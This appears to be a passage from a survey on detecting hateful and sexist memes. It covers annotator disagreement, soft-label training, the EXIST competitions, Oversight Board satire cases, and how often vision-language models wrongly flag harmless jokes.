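Annotators from the same country also often disagreed in Bui and colleagues' study. Krippendorff's alpha within each country was between 0.39 and 0.47. Given how the labels were split, this means that two annotators from the same country agreed on roughly 70% to 74% of memes.

Most research on how annotators' identities and attitudes affect their labels uses text or AI-generated images, but a small British study used memes. In *Racial microaggressions and perceptions of Internet memes*, Williams, Oliver and colleagues (2016) asked 113 students (77 White, 36 people of colour) to rate five memes that drew on racial stereotypes or inequality. One showed a Black doll priced lower than a matching White doll. The students also rated edited versions without the racial element, such as the same two dolls at equal prices.

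On a scale from 1 to 7, people of colour rated the racial memes 4.68 for offensiveness on average, and White students rated them 4.15. Williams and colleagues say the groups did not reliably differ on these memes. However, they tested whether the gap was larger for the racial memes than for the edited ones, and it was not. The published averages imply that the 0.53 gap on the racial memes alone would be unlikely to arise by chance.

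Experience of racial slights predicted the ratings better than group membership did. The students reported how often in the previous six months they had faced slights because of their race, such as someone avoiding them on the street. Among people of colour, those with more such experiences found the racial memes more offensive. The study found no such relationship among White students. It cannot prove that the experiences caused the higher ratings, because people who notice slights more readily may also notice them in memes. With 36 people of colour, it also gives only a rough idea of how strong the relationship is.

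A much larger study used AI-generated images. Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, recruited 637 people in 30 groups defined by gender, age and ethnicity, and had them rate how harmful they found 1,000 images. They report the differences as the probability that a person from one group gives a higher score than a person from another, where 0.5 means no difference:

| Comparison | Harmful to me | Harmful to others |
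|---|---:|---:|
| Black raters higher than White raters | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Women higher than men | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Aged 18 to 27 higher than aged 44 and over | 0.503 | 0.502 |

The differences by ethnicity and gender are real but small, and the age difference is negligible. Knowing that a rater is a Black woman therefore does little to help predict how she will rate a particular image. The groups' ratings were closer when people estimated how harmful others would find an image, so the wording of the question matters too.

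Combinations of characteristics were more informative than single ones. Rastogi and colleagues divided each group's internal agreement by its agreement with everyone else, so a ratio above 1 means members agree more with each other than with outsiders. The ratio was 1.12 for Black raters as a whole and 1.39 for the youngest Black raters. Agreement among all raters was still low, at 0.24, partly because the researchers had deliberately chosen images that divided trained raters.

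Training does not remove such differences. *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (2024), which also used AI-generated images, found that people from varied backgrounds disagreed with experts more about images showing bias than about sexual or violent ones. If experts settle the disputed cases in a dataset of racist memes, their views may shape the labels where opinions differ most.

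Annotators' attitudes can affect their labels, as can their identity. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) reports two studies of text in which more conservative annotators, and those who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs, were less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. They were also more likely to rate posts in the African American English dialect as toxic. The first result probably reflects a difference in judgement, since the anti-Black posts were not hard to understand. The second could come from prejudice against the dialect or from misunderstanding it.

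*The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (Sang and Stanton, 2021) found that patterns in how 170 people rated text differed with age and personality. It did not show that older or more agreeable people find more hate. The study used only two posts, one hateful and one neutral, and 143 of the 170 people were in the youngest age group.

Researchers often cannot check whether such differences have affected a dataset. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate speech datasets, found that 78 of them, more than half, did not report who the annotators were. Only three reported annotators' political leanings, and only six reported their sexual orientation. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) recommends choosing annotators deliberately and prioritising members of the communities that the language harms, which matters particularly for reclaimed slurs.

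### Which country's labels do models match?

Bui and colleagues also asked five large vision-language models, including GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, whether each meme was hateful, without training them on the dataset. They tried all five languages, with and without the caption typed out in the prompt, for 50 settings in total. The model's answers matched the American labels best in 42 settings and the Indian labels worst in 30.

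When the memes were in English, GPT-4o matched 75.8% of the American labels, 72.2% of the German, 69.2% of the Mexican, 68.7% of the Chinese and 63.1% of the Indian ones. The American annotators agreed with one another slightly more than the others did, which makes their majority label easier to predict, but this difference is too small to explain the gap of almost 13 points between the American and Indian results. The memes came from an English-language site, so they may also suit American viewers and models trained largely on English text, which could explain some of the gap. All 50 settings used the same five models and the same 300 memes, so they are not independent tests.

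Changing the prompt did not reliably help. Writing it in the country's main language had no consistent effect, and naming the country usually lowered accuracy slightly. Fine-tuning worked better. Bui and colleagues trained a small version of Qwen2-VL separately on each country's labels, and training on Indian labels raised its agreement with them from 62.3% to 69.4%.

Labels from other countries produced most of that gain too. A version trained on Chinese labels matched 68.8% of the Indian labels, and one trained on American labels matched 65.9%. Local labels gave the best result for every country, but with only 300 memes, a lead of less than a point could easily be chance.

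### Newer models and other remedies

Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *From Native Memes to Global Moderation*, tested seven general-purpose models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick, on six existing datasets in Arabic, Bengali, English, German, Italian and Spanish. They concluded that the models converge towards Western norms.

Their test leaves open whether the newer models, or any released since, still match American labels best. Each meme has labels from only one dataset, so the Arabic memes have no American labels to compare with the Arabic ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a higher F1 on Arabic memes (0.76) than on English ones (0.65), but this does not show that it understands Arabic culture better, because the datasets differ in difficulty, definitions and share of hateful memes.

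The experiment is more useful for comparing remedies, because each model judged the same memes under different conditions. Wang and colleagues varied the language of the prompt and whether it included one example of each label. Native speakers chose the examples as typical of the local meme culture. The table shows average F1 over the six languages for four of the models. InstructBLIP is an older and weaker open model.

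| Model | English prompt | Local-language prompt | English prompt with examples | Local-language prompt with examples |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.59 |

Wang and colleagues' abstract describes prompts in the local language as a significant improvement, but without examples these prompts lowered the average for five of the seven models. GPT-4o mini did especially badly in Arabic, where it wrongly flagged 57% of harmless memes with an Arabic prompt, up from 22% with an English one. Adding examples reduced this to 10%.

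The examples helped weaker models most and made almost no difference to Gemini. Wang and colleagues used one fixed set for each language, so other examples might work better or worse. The German results are particularly uncertain. Most of the published error rates for the main models are consistent with a test of only about 19 German memes. The memes in the German dataset also appear to be translated from English, although the researchers describe all six datasets as local.

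Translating captions into English before detection made results worse for every model. In one Arabic meme, a person arguing with a partner complains, in a literal translation, "You made me hate girls." Arabic speakers would take this as harmless exaggeration, close to "you've put me off dating", but the English version combines "hate" with a protected group, and a model flagged it. The model had the original Arabic as well as the misleading translation, because the text was still in the picture.

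## Can a detector learn from disagreement instead of a majority vote?

Suppose six people label a meme and four of them call it sexist. A majority vote labels it "sexist", just as it would if all six had agreed. A soft label keeps the proportion, 4/6 or about 0.67, and a detector can learn to predict that number.

The best prediction depends on which label is used. Suppose one detector gives the meme a 0.7 probability of being sexist and another gives it 0.9. With the majority label, 0.9 is better because the target is 1. With the soft label, 0.7 is better because it is close to the share of annotators who said yes.

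Detectors that learn from soft labels usually minimise the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for a yes-or-no question is:

KL = p ln(p / q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p) / (1 − q))

Here p is the share of annotators who said yes and q is the detector's prediction. The formula gives 0 when p and q are equal. With a majority label of "yes", p is 1 and the formula becomes −ln q.

| Prediction | Loss with the majority label | Loss with the soft label |
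|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.7 | 0.36 | 0.003 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.20 |

### The EXIST competitions

The largest test of soft labels on memes is EXIST, a series of competitions on detecting sexism in social media, which added memes in 2024. According to *Overview of EXIST 2025* (Plaza, Carrillo-de-Albornoz and colleagues, 2025), the organisers searched Google Images for 250 English and Spanish terms and took the top 100 results for each. They then removed advertisements, duplicates and pictures without text, and chose memes at random from the rest. Six crowd workers labelled each meme. The 2026 edition has 3,984 memes for training and 1,053 for testing.

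Detectors have to predict whether a meme is sexist, whether its maker meant to promote sexism ("direct") or condemn it ("judgemental"), and which of five categories it belongs to, such as objectification or sexual violence. Memes that criticise sexism also count as sexist in the first task, so a detector that did this task perfectly would still flag feminist jokes.

*Why EXIST?*, the organisers' page for EXIST 2026, describes two ways of scoring a detector. Hard scoring compares the detector's answer with a single label, sexist or not sexist, which at least four of the six annotators must have chosen. It excludes memes with a three-three tie, which make up 614 of the training memes, or 15%, according to Chaviaras, Lymperaiou and Voulodimos (2026), who entered the competition. Soft scoring keeps every meme and compares the detector's probabilities with the proportion of annotators who chose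 each label.

Both versions use a measure called ICM, which gives more credit for getting rare labels right:

ICM = 2 × IC(prediction) + 2 × IC(label) − 3 × IC(both together)

A label's information content (IC) is −log₂ of the share of memes that have it. About 59% of the training memes with a hard label are sexist, so "sexist" has an IC of 0.75 and "not sexist" has an IC of 1.30. A correct answer earns the IC of its label, and a wrong one loses the sum of both ICs, 2.05. In the soft version, a vote share counts for more if few memes reach it. The organisers then rescale the result so that a perfect answer scores 1. A score of 0.5 means that gains and losses cancel out, not that half the answers are right.

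| Question | Best soft score, 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Is the meme sexist? | – | 0.51 | at least 0.54 |
| What did its maker intend? | – | 0.33 | at least 0.43 |
| Which categories does it belong to? | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.35 |

The 2024 figure comes from the leaderboard of EXIST 2024 (2024). The "at least" figures belong to a team that came fourth on those two questions in 2026. The unscaled score for a perfect answer is almost the same each year, so the test labels can hardly have changed and the improvement is probably real. But the number of soft entries also grew, from only 8, 5 and 6 on the three questions in 2025 to 118 on the question about intention alone in 2026.

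The category scores are low partly because annotators disagree so much about the categories. *Human-Centered Multimodal Fusion for Sexism Detection in Memes* reports a Fleiss' kappa of only 0.10 for "misogyny and non-sexual violence".

*AI Wizards at EXIST 2026* (Fasulo, Gravina and colleagues, 2026) describes the simple system that won the category question that year. The team used Google's Gemini Embedding 2, unchanged, to turn each meme into an embedding, and trained only a small network on top with KL divergence. The network predicts the share of annotators who would call the meme sexist, then the share who would choose each category if it is sexist. The system multiplies the two, so if the shares are 0.7 and 0.5, it predicts that 35% of annotators would choose that category.

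The organisers had also recorded brain activity (EEG), eye movements and heart rate from people looking at the memes, hoping to capture reactions that labels miss. Fasulo and colleagues tested 80 EEG measurements and left them out because none reliably distinguished the groups of memes by itself. They did not test eye movements or heart rate.

A detector can be better at predicting how annotators' votes split (soft scoring) than at predicting the majority label (hard scoring). Fasulo and colleagues came fourth in soft scoring but fourteenth in hard scoring on whether a meme was sexist. They had not tuned the threshold that turns a probability into a yes or no, which probably explains some of the drop. In 2025, a team that prompted Anthropic's Claude 3.7 got the best hard result, an F1 of 0.78 for sexist memes, compared with 0.68 for calling every meme sexist.

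### An entry that never saw the pictures

Munisamy, Raguveer and Kuila (2026), in *BioSentinel at EXIST 2026*, tackled the question about intention using only the memes' text. Their system works as follows:

1. Software extracts the text from the meme.
2. XLM-RoBERTa, a language model that handles both English and Spanish, turns the text into an embedding.
3. A small network converts the embedding into probabilities for "not sexist", "direct" and "judgemental".
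4. Training compares these with the six votes. If four annotators chose "direct" and one chose each of the others, the soft label is 0.67, 0.17 and 0.17.

The training loss was 70% KL divergence on the soft labels and 30% ordinary loss on the majority labels, with extra weight for the rare "judgemental" memes. Munisamy and colleagues trained the same model in three ways to find out what each part contributed, then tested it on held-out memes.

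| Trained on | Soft score | Macro F1 on majority labels |
|---|---:|---:|
| Majority labels only | 0.14 | 0.35 |
| Soft labels only | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Both | 0.32 | 0.35 |

With soft labels, the model was no better at predicting the majority label, but its score for predicting how annotators' labels would be distributed rose from 0.14 to 0.31. Each figure comes from one split of the data, so small differences mean little, but this increase is large.

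The system's soft score in the competition was 0.32, placing it 40th of 118. Giving every meme the same average proportions would have scored 0.28, so reading the text added about 0.04. Fasulo and colleagues, whose embeddings included the picture, reached 0.43 on the same question, but their language component was newer and stronger, so the picture may not account for the whole difference. Chaviaras and colleagues made a more controlled comparison on whether memes were sexist. Their system already used the text and an automatic description of the picture, and adding CLIP's embedding of the picture itself raised its unscaled soft score from −0.66 to −0.49.

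The text-only system was worst at recognising memes that condemn sexism, with an F1 of 0.07 on the held-back memes. One caption describes a family meal at which the father gets the biggest piece of fried fish and the mother the smallest. Four of six annotators took this as criticism of sexism, but the model gave "not sexist" a probability of 63%. Munisamy and colleagues suggest that the lack of pictures contributed to such errors. But most readers could probably understand the complaint here from the caption alone, so the model seems to have missed an implication in the text too.

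### Predicting each annotator's vote

A soft label records the share of annotators who said yes, but not who they were. If two of six annotators call a meme sexist, the label is 0.33 whether those two are the only women in the group or two people who call nearly every meme sexist.

Annotator-level models keep this information. In a common design, one shared model turns the meme into an embedding, and a separate small output layer for each annotator predicts that person's answer. Each output layer learns only from the memes its annotator labelled, while the shared model learns from all the labelled memes. The system can then count the predicted votes or report how they split.

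This also helps to explain a score of 0.5. Suppose the predictions for six annotators are 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The model is predicting a real dispute and which annotators will be on each side. If all six predictions are 0.5, the model can't predict how any of them will label the meme. The average is the same, and a detector trained on soft labels would output 0.5 in both cases.

The drawback is that each annotator must label many memes, and a new annotator has no output layer. Researchers developed these models mainly on text. Plaza and colleagues describe an entry of this general kind for tweets in 2025, but none for memes. The tweet entry also used the annotators' gender, ethnicity and age.

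### Choosing a jury

Jury learning, which Mitchell Gordon and colleagues proposed in 2022 and developed on written comments, lets a moderator choose whose judgements count:

1. A model learns to predict how each annotator in a dataset would label a new item, using the item, the person's earlier labels and their background.
2. The moderator decides who should sit on the jury, for example twelve people, half of them women.
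3. The system draws annotators who fit the description, predicts their votes and combines them.
4. It repeats the draw many times and uses the middle result, so that the verdict does not depend on one lucky selection.

The jury's composition can change the verdict. Suppose the model predicts that 80% of the Black annotators in a dataset would call an ape meme hateful, and 40% of the others would. A jury of twelve with two Black members would cast an average of 5.6 votes for "hateful", just under half. With six Black members, it would cast an average of 7.2, a majority.

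In a majority vote, the jury is whoever signed up to label memes. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, point out that American workers on Mechanical Turk, a large crowdsourcing site, are disproportionately young and white. They argue that researchers should decide openly whose views a label represents. Jury learning requires researchers to make that decision but doesn't guide it, and a moderator could pick a jury to get the verdict they already want.

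### Testing with simulated readers

Researchers can also account for disagreement when they evaluate a model. *MemeArena* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4o to invent three readers for each meme: one whose background is closely related to it, one with a looser connection, and one who comes across it by chance. The model being tested has to explain, from each reader's position, how the meme could do harm. Four judge models merge the answers of all the tested models into a shared guideline, then use it to decide which of two answers is better. The tested models are ranked by their wins and losses, as in chess.

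Gemini 2 ranked first among 15 models, winning 90% of its comparisons, and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL ranked second. Both were also judges. Chen and colleagues took some precautions against favouritism, such as not letting a judge add its own answer to the guideline. With the shared guideline, the judges' rankings had an average similarity of 0.98 out of 1 to the panel's combined ranking, compared with 0.89 when each judge used its own answer as the reference.

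The judges agree with one another, but possibly because they share the same blind spots. The readers are also artificial, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they may not cover the range of real readers. All the memes came from the harmful part of existing datasets, so no reader could be right to find one harmless. MemeArena tests how well a model explains harm from an assigned viewpoint, but not whether it can predict which real people would object.

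### The case for keeping disagreement

Researchers have long treated disagreement between annotators as error. Fleisig and colleagues argue that this confuses statistical bias, which is distance from the average, with prejudice. An annotator whose answers are far from the average may be right because they belong to the group under attack and know what the meme refers to. In that case, the average answer reflects prejudice or ignorance, and a majority vote discards the best-informed answer.

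The meme about New Year in Cologne, which only the German annotators considered hateful, is a possible example. A majority vote among the five countries would label it harmless, while a soft label would record that one in five objected. But a detector that learned to predict 0.2 would still leave the meme up if the platform removed only memes above 0.5. Keeping disagreement in the training data protects an informed minority only if the decision to remove a meme takes that disagreement into account. It also doesn't help when everybody makes the same mistake, as with the Croatian video about rats, which about 40 moderators had passed.

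### What should a platform do with a split vote?

A platform can still use the probabilities from a detector trained on soft labels to decide what to do with a meme. The most practical objection to soft labels is that a meme must be either removed or left up, but a platform might remove memes that score above 0.9, leave up those below 0.3 and send the rest to human moderators. It could also set a lower removal threshold for threats than for crude jokes, because wrongly leaving up a threat does more damage.

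EXIST tests only whether detectors can predict how annotators split, not whether sending disputed memes to moderators leads to better decisions. The moderators might be as divided as the annotators. Human review should help most with disputes over what a meme means, because in a dispute over how to judge it, another reviewer only adds one more vote.

### Careless labels and small samples

An annotator who clicks at random may look like someone with an unusual opinion, so removing everybody who often disagrees with the majority would remove both. Fleisig and colleagues recommend checks that do not depend on agreement between annotators, such as asking people the same question twice, adding a few items with obvious answers, or giving them several rounds of qualifying tasks. Other researchers have used such checks in labelling projects, but a careful annotator can still misunderstand a meme.

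Six annotators also give only a rough idea of what a wider population thinks. If four of six call a meme sexist, the true share among people like them could plausibly be between 22% and 96%. The prediction of 0.9 that was penalised so heavily under the soft label might therefore be closer to the true share than 0.7. Majority labels have the same weakness, but it is harder to see. If a population were split exactly in half over a meme, six randomly chosen members would still produce a majority 69% of the time.

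Many of these errors cancel out over thousands of memes, so a detector can learn useful proportions from small groups of annotators, but only if those annotators resemble the population of interest. More annotators per meme would give better proportions, but hiring them from the same narrow pool would only measure that pool's opinion more precisely.

Some researchers leave out the most disputed memes even when training on soft labels. Chaviaras and colleagues excluded memes that evenly split the annotators from training as "unresolvable noise", although a tie has a usable soft label of 0.5.

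### Predicting views from identity

A model given an annotator's race, gender and age may learn to treat everyone in a group alike, which would be unfair and often inaccurate. Fleisig and colleagues cite research on hate speech in which gender, age, education and sexual orientation were weak predictors of how people label text. In another study, race helped predict labels, but people's social media use and their opinion of whether toxic content is a problem also helped greatly. Rastogi and colleagues found small differences between groups rating AI-generated images, which also suggests that demographics predict only part of how individuals label content.

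Chaviaras and colleagues gave their detector the demographic make-up of each meme's annotators, such as the proportion who were women. They did not report a version without this information, so their results do not show whether it helped. A platform would also have to invent these proportions for a new meme, because nobody has labelled it yet.

Learning from each person's earlier labels avoids some of the stereotyping, because two women who labelled differently get different predictions. But someone still has to decide which views deserve weight. A soft label gives the votes of annotators with racist beliefs the same weight as anyone else's, and a detector trained on it may rate racist memes as less likely to be hateful. Fleisig and colleagues recommend setting the limits of acceptable disagreement before labelling starts. For example, a platform could state in its rules that an ape comparison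 is an attack, and ask annotators only whether the meme makes one.

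## Can a detector tell satire from hate?

A rule that treats every comparison of people to apes as an attack would also flag a cartoon that mocks people for making such comparisons. Satire has to show the view it ridicules, so a satirical meme can contain the same words and pictures as a hateful one. The difference is whether the person who posts it endorses the view or rejects it.

Suppose a cartoon shows a politician pointing at a dinghy full of toddlers and shouting "here come the rats". Most viewers would think it mocks the politician, because the toddlers are plainly harmless. But if an anti-immigrant group reposted it with clapping emojis, the same cartoon could become an attack on the children and their families. A detector that receives only the cartoon must give both posts the same label, so it will get one of them wrong.

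Some clues to stance are in the meme itself, such as a format people recognise as mockery. Others come from outside it, such as who posted it and what it replies to. For example, a picture posted in reply to a racist remark may be a rebuttal.

### The "two buttons" meme

The Oversight Board's *“Two buttons” meme* concerns a comment that an American Facebook user posted in December 2020, a version of a well-known cartoon in which a sweating man has to choose between two red buttons. The user replaced the man's face with a Turkish flag and labelled the buttons "The Armenian Genocide is a lie" and "The Armenians were terrorists that deserved it".

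People usually use this format to expose a contradiction. The joke here depends on both buttons, because nobody can consistently claim that a massacre never happened and that its victims deserved it. The flag attributes both claims to Turkey, whose government denies the genocide. Without the flag, the user might seem to be making the claims. A detector that scored the text alone would find a sentence calling an ethnic group terrorists, which Facebook's hate speech rule prohibited.

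Facebook removed the comment on the day it appeared, after a user in Sri Lanka reported it. Of the two moderators who reviewed it, one thought it broke the hate speech rule and the other thought it broke a rule against cruel and insensitive content. Facebook first relied on the cruelty rule, then switched to the hate speech rule when the commenter appealed, without telling them. It objected only to the button about terrorists, because its ban on denying genocide covered only the Holocaust.

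The hate speech rule let people repeat hateful claims to condemn them if they made their intention clear. Facebook argued that this user had not, because viewers could see the sweating man as either condemning or embracing the two statements. A sweating man might be ambiguous in other contexts, but in this meme format he sweats because his two options conflict.

Facebook also had an exception for satire, which it defined as using irony, exaggeration, mockery or absurdity to expose or criticise people, behaviour or opinions. The published rules left this exception out, so users could not have known about it. Meta's public statement on the case, in *Comment related to Armenian people and the Armenian Genocide* (2023), even says that Facebook does not allow hate speech in the context of satire. A broader exception for humour had ended in 2020. Facebook told the Oversight Board that it could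 not define what people find funny in a way that worked at its scale.

In May 2021, a majority of the Board restored the comment. They judged the meme as a whole, citing the flag, the sweating, and the emoji the user had put before the meme, a "thinking face" that people often use sarcastically. They thought it would be wrong to remove criticism of the Turkish government in the name of protecting Armenians. They also argued that satire loses some of its effect if people have to declare what they mean.

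The minority thought the user might have been endorsing the claims. They pointed out that the user had not properly explained the joke, and argued that satire can be ambiguous but its target should be clear. The majority's reading is more convincing, because the minority's does not explain why someone who believed the claims would present them as a contradiction and put a flag on the person struggling with it.

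The surrounding conversation would have been little help to a detector. The comment appeared under a picture of a person in a niqab, on a page for discussing religion from a secular perspective. Understanding it required knowing the meme format and the Turkish government's position on the genocide.

### Letting users explain

The Board recommended that Facebook publish the satire exception, give moderators time to consult local experts, and let users say in an appeal that an exception applied to their post. Meta later added the exception to its public rules. It also began letting users add context to an appeal, on Facebook in August 2023 and on Instagram that November.

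According to the Oversight Board's *2023 Annual Report Shows Board’s Impact on Meta* (2024), Meta received more than 7 million appeals against hate speech removals in February 2024, and eight in ten of the users added context. Of those, one in three chose "it was a joke", which would be nearly 2 million appeals, and one in five said they had meant to raise awareness.

The total may cover more than hate speech. Meta's *Adding Context to User Appeals* (2025) gives 7.3 million as the number of appeals across Facebook and Instagram that month, and describes the option as available for any policy. The figures count what users claimed and do not show how many claims were true or how many appeals succeeded.

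"It was a joke" is also a weak defence. Someone who posts a racist joke can honestly choose that answer, but the satire exception requires the post to mock or criticise the hateful view. A moderator can treat the answer as a reason to look for satire, but still has to find it in the post.

Meta still made mistakes about satire after it published the exception. In the Oversight Board's *Elon Musk Satire* case (2024), Meta had removed an invented conversation on X that made fun of how Musk reacts to offensive posts. It did so under its policy on dangerous individuals and organisations, so the problem goes beyond hate speech rules. Meta reversed its decision after the Board raised the case.

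### Holocaust denial as "fun facts"

Jokes can also be hateful, and a platform that is too lenient with humour will leave hateful jokes up. The Oversight Board's *Holocaust Denial* (2024) describes an Instagram meme of Squidward, a character from the children's cartoon *SpongeBob SquarePants*. A speech bubble headed "Fun Facts About The Holocaust" contained false claims that cast doubt on the number of Jewish victims and on the crematoria at Auschwitz.

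The meme went up in September 2020 and was still online in May 2023, although users had reported it six times. Automated systems handled four of the reports, either judging the meme acceptable or closing the report under a policy Meta had introduced early in the COVID-19 pandemic to reduce human reviewers' workload. Human reviewers handled the other two and cleared the meme both times.

The first human review took place five days before Meta explicitly banned Holocaust denial. Meta told the Board that it would not have removed such a post under the old rules. The Board disagreed, because those rules already prohibited mocking the victims of hate crimes. The second review, in May 2023, was a mistake however the old rules are read, because the explicit ban was by then in force. The user who had reported the meme appealed, but Meta automatically closed the appeal under its pandemic policy, which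 was still in force. Meta removed the meme only after the Board took up the case.

Meta does not require reviewers to record why they leave a post up, so we cannot tell whether these reviewers took the meme for a harmless joke, overlooked the text or did not know about the new ban.

The person who posted the Squidward meme told the Board they were a comedian parodying the far right. Under Meta's satire exception, a post has to satirise the hateful claims or attribute them to someone else in order to criticise them. The "two buttons" meme did this with a flag and a contradiction. The Squidward meme did not attribute the claims to anyone, and the Board found that it repeated the usual arguments of Holocaust deniers without exaggeration. When other users objected, the poster replied that the claims were "real history".

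Research commissioned by the Board found that people often use children's cartoon characters to get past moderation and reach younger audiences. Squidward appears in several kinds of antisemitic meme. A detector that learned to treat cartoon characters and jokey headings as signs of harmless humour would therefore make the same mistake as Meta's reviewers.

### Labelling hate, stance and humour separately

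Most datasets give a meme one label for hate, which does not record whether the meme was meant as a joke or which side it supported. *MemeCLIP* (Shah, Shiwakoti and colleagues, 2024) introduced PrideMM, a dataset that records both. It contains 5,063 images about the LGBTQ+ Pride movement, including some posters and infographics, collected from Facebook, Twitter and Reddit. Five annotators, all Indian university students, answered up to four questions about each image. They had to judge whether its maker intended it to be funny, regardless of whether they found it funny.

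The table shows how well the annotators agreed by the end of their training and how accurate Shah and colleagues' detector, MemeCLIP, was on each question.

| Question | Possible answers | Share with the commonest answer | Fleiss' kappa | MemeCLIP accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Is it hateful? | 2 | 51% | 0.74 | 76.1% |
| Whom does the hate target? | 4 | 47% | 0.81 | 66.1% |
| Does it support or oppose the movement, or neither? | 3 | 38% | 0.75 | 62.0% |
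| Is it meant to be humorous? | 2 | 68% | 0.74 | 80.3% |

The agreement is good, but it seems to have been measured on a final practice batch of only 50 images, which the annotators discussed as they worked. In the first practice round, kappa was between 0.60 and 0.68.

MemeCLIP is another small classifier built on CLIP embeddings, and it works as follows:

1. CLIP turns the image and its extracted text into embeddings. CLIP itself stays unchanged.
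2. A small layer transforms each embedding, which helps to separate a picture from an ironic caption that contradicts it.
3. A small network called an adapter adjusts each embedding to memes. The system mixes the adjusted version with the original, αA(F) + (1 − α)F, where F is the embedding, A(F) the adapter's output and α the adapter's weight. Keeping some of the original makes the system less likely to memorise a small dataset.
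4. The system multiplies the two embeddings number by number and chooses the label whose own vector points in the most similar direction.

MemeCLIP is least accurate on stance, but stance has three possible answers that are fairly evenly distributed. Always choosing "support" would be right only 38% of the time. MemeCLIP beats that by 24 percentage points, compared with 13 for humour, but still gets the stance wrong in more than a third of cases. A version of CLIP that received only the image, which includes the visible caption, was 61.0% accurate, so combining the image with the extracted text added little.

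MemeCLIP also does not use its stance prediction to decide whether a meme is hateful. In one example, it classified a hateful meme as harmless and neutral, yet gave "community" as the target of the hate. A system that combined these predictions could at least detect such a conflict. However, it could not treat every supportive meme as harmless, because a meme can support Pride and attack a religious group.

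PrideMM also defines hate broadly. Among its hateful images, 12% target organisations, such as a restaurant chain or the government, and 10% target individuals, such as politicians. Satire often has the same targets. Facebook's definition for the Hateful Memes dataset would exclude many such attacks, but a detector trained on PrideMM could learn to flag them.

ProKDA, the best detector described earlier, correctly classifies about 80% of PrideMM's memes as hateful or harmless. Neither that figure nor Shah and colleagues' main results, which score each question separately, show how often a detector flags satire. PrideMM has 3,421 humorous images and only 2,482 hateful ones, so at least 939 must be humorous and harmless. Researchers could count how many of these a detector flags, especially among those that support the movement. (*Improving Multimodal Hateful Meme Detection Exploiting LMM-Generated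 Knowledge* (2025) found that 361 of the published images were corrupted, so slightly fewer are available.) That count would still test humour in general, because PrideMM has no separate label for satire.

### How often do models flag harmless jokes?

Few experiments report how often a detector wrongly flags satire or memes that condemn prejudice, which is its false positive rate on those memes. Overall accuracy can hide these errors. If 20 of 1,000 test memes are harmless satire, flagging all 20 would lower a detector's accuracy by only two percentage points.

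The closest test uses ordinary jokes rather than satire. *Harm or Humor* (Sharshar, Elgendy and colleagues, 2026) uses 3,701 English memes, all meant as jokes. Seven annotators labelled them by majority vote, classing 2,286 as "safe" and the rest as harmful, either explicitly or in a way that required some background knowledge to understand. The paper reports accuracy and recall, which are enough to calculate how many safe memes each model wrongly flagged. GPT-5.2, for example, classified about 2,765 memes correctly, including about 805 harmful ones. It therefore classified about 1,960 safe memes correctly and wrongly flagged about 326.

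| Model | Implicitly harmful memes caught | Explicitly harmful memes caught | Safe memes wrongly flagged (calculated) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.2 | 49.7% | 88.5% | 14% |
| GPT-4o | 45.1% | 80.5% | 12% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33.7% | 81.2% | 8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.5% | 61.3% | 2% |

Gemini 3 Pro flagged only 2% of safe jokes as harmful, but it missed nearly nine in ten of the implicitly harmful ones. The 2% includes any safe memes it refused to process, because Sharshar and colleagues counted empty answers as "harmful".

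These rates probably understate the problem for satire. The annotation guideline reserved "safe" for jokes with no sexual, violent, racial, religious or similar themes. An anti-racist cartoon about slavery would count as harmful, and a model that correctly recognised it as satire and labelled it safe would be marked wrong.

In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), Chowdhury, Hasan and colleagues tested four older, small models on 250 harmless and 250 hateful memes from Facebook's dataset. Without examples in the prompt, GPT-4o mini wrongly flagged 23% of the harmless memes as hateful, and Qwen2-7B wrongly flagged 14%. The harmless memes include many deliberately difficult benign confounders, but they are not a sample of satire.

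The researchers also read the models' explanations, which suggest how a detector might misjudge satire. Two models flagged a harmless meme, apparently because it contained the word "Jewish". Two also cleared a picture of a distressed immigrant family captioned "family trip in Mexico", because they took the caption literally. A model that reads literally can mistake satire for hate when it repeats hateful words, and can miss cruelty expressed in friendly language.

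The text-only EXIST entry recognised hardly any memes that condemned sexism. This is the nearest result for counter-speech, which answers or condemns hate. Vision-language models, which also process the images, may do much better.

### Can instructions or context help?

Stopping a detector from excusing hateful memes as jokes can make it flag more harmless ones. In *Read as You See*, Pan, Quan and colleagues (2025) used a small vision-language model to describe each meme, then gave the description and written guidelines to a language model. They had found that language models tend to interpret memes charitably, so the guidelines included an instruction not to assume a playful or humorous intent, along with exceptions to prevent excessive censorship.

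On PrideMM, the guidelines raised the accuracy of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 from 66.5% to 71.6%. But Pan and colleagues found cases where a model applied them too strictly and treated sarcasm or parody in a political debate as making light of serious issues. Telling a model to treat humour as suspect should improve accuracy on the Squidward type of meme and reduce it on the "two buttons" type, although the published scores don't report the two types separately.

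A meme's stance may be visible only in the surrounding post, but giving a model that post can make it flag more harmless memes. In *Is AI Ready for Multimodal Hate Speech Detection?*, Xing, Chai and colleagues (2026) tested this on 2,455 memes from X, 4chan and the Chinese platform Weibo. With the post included, Gemini 3's recall rose from 42% to 60%, but its precision fell from 93% to 86%. The published figures imply that it flagged about 4% of the harmless memes without the post and 11% with it. For GPT-4o, the rate rose from about 6% to 20%. Five of the eight models flagged more harmless memes when they had the post.

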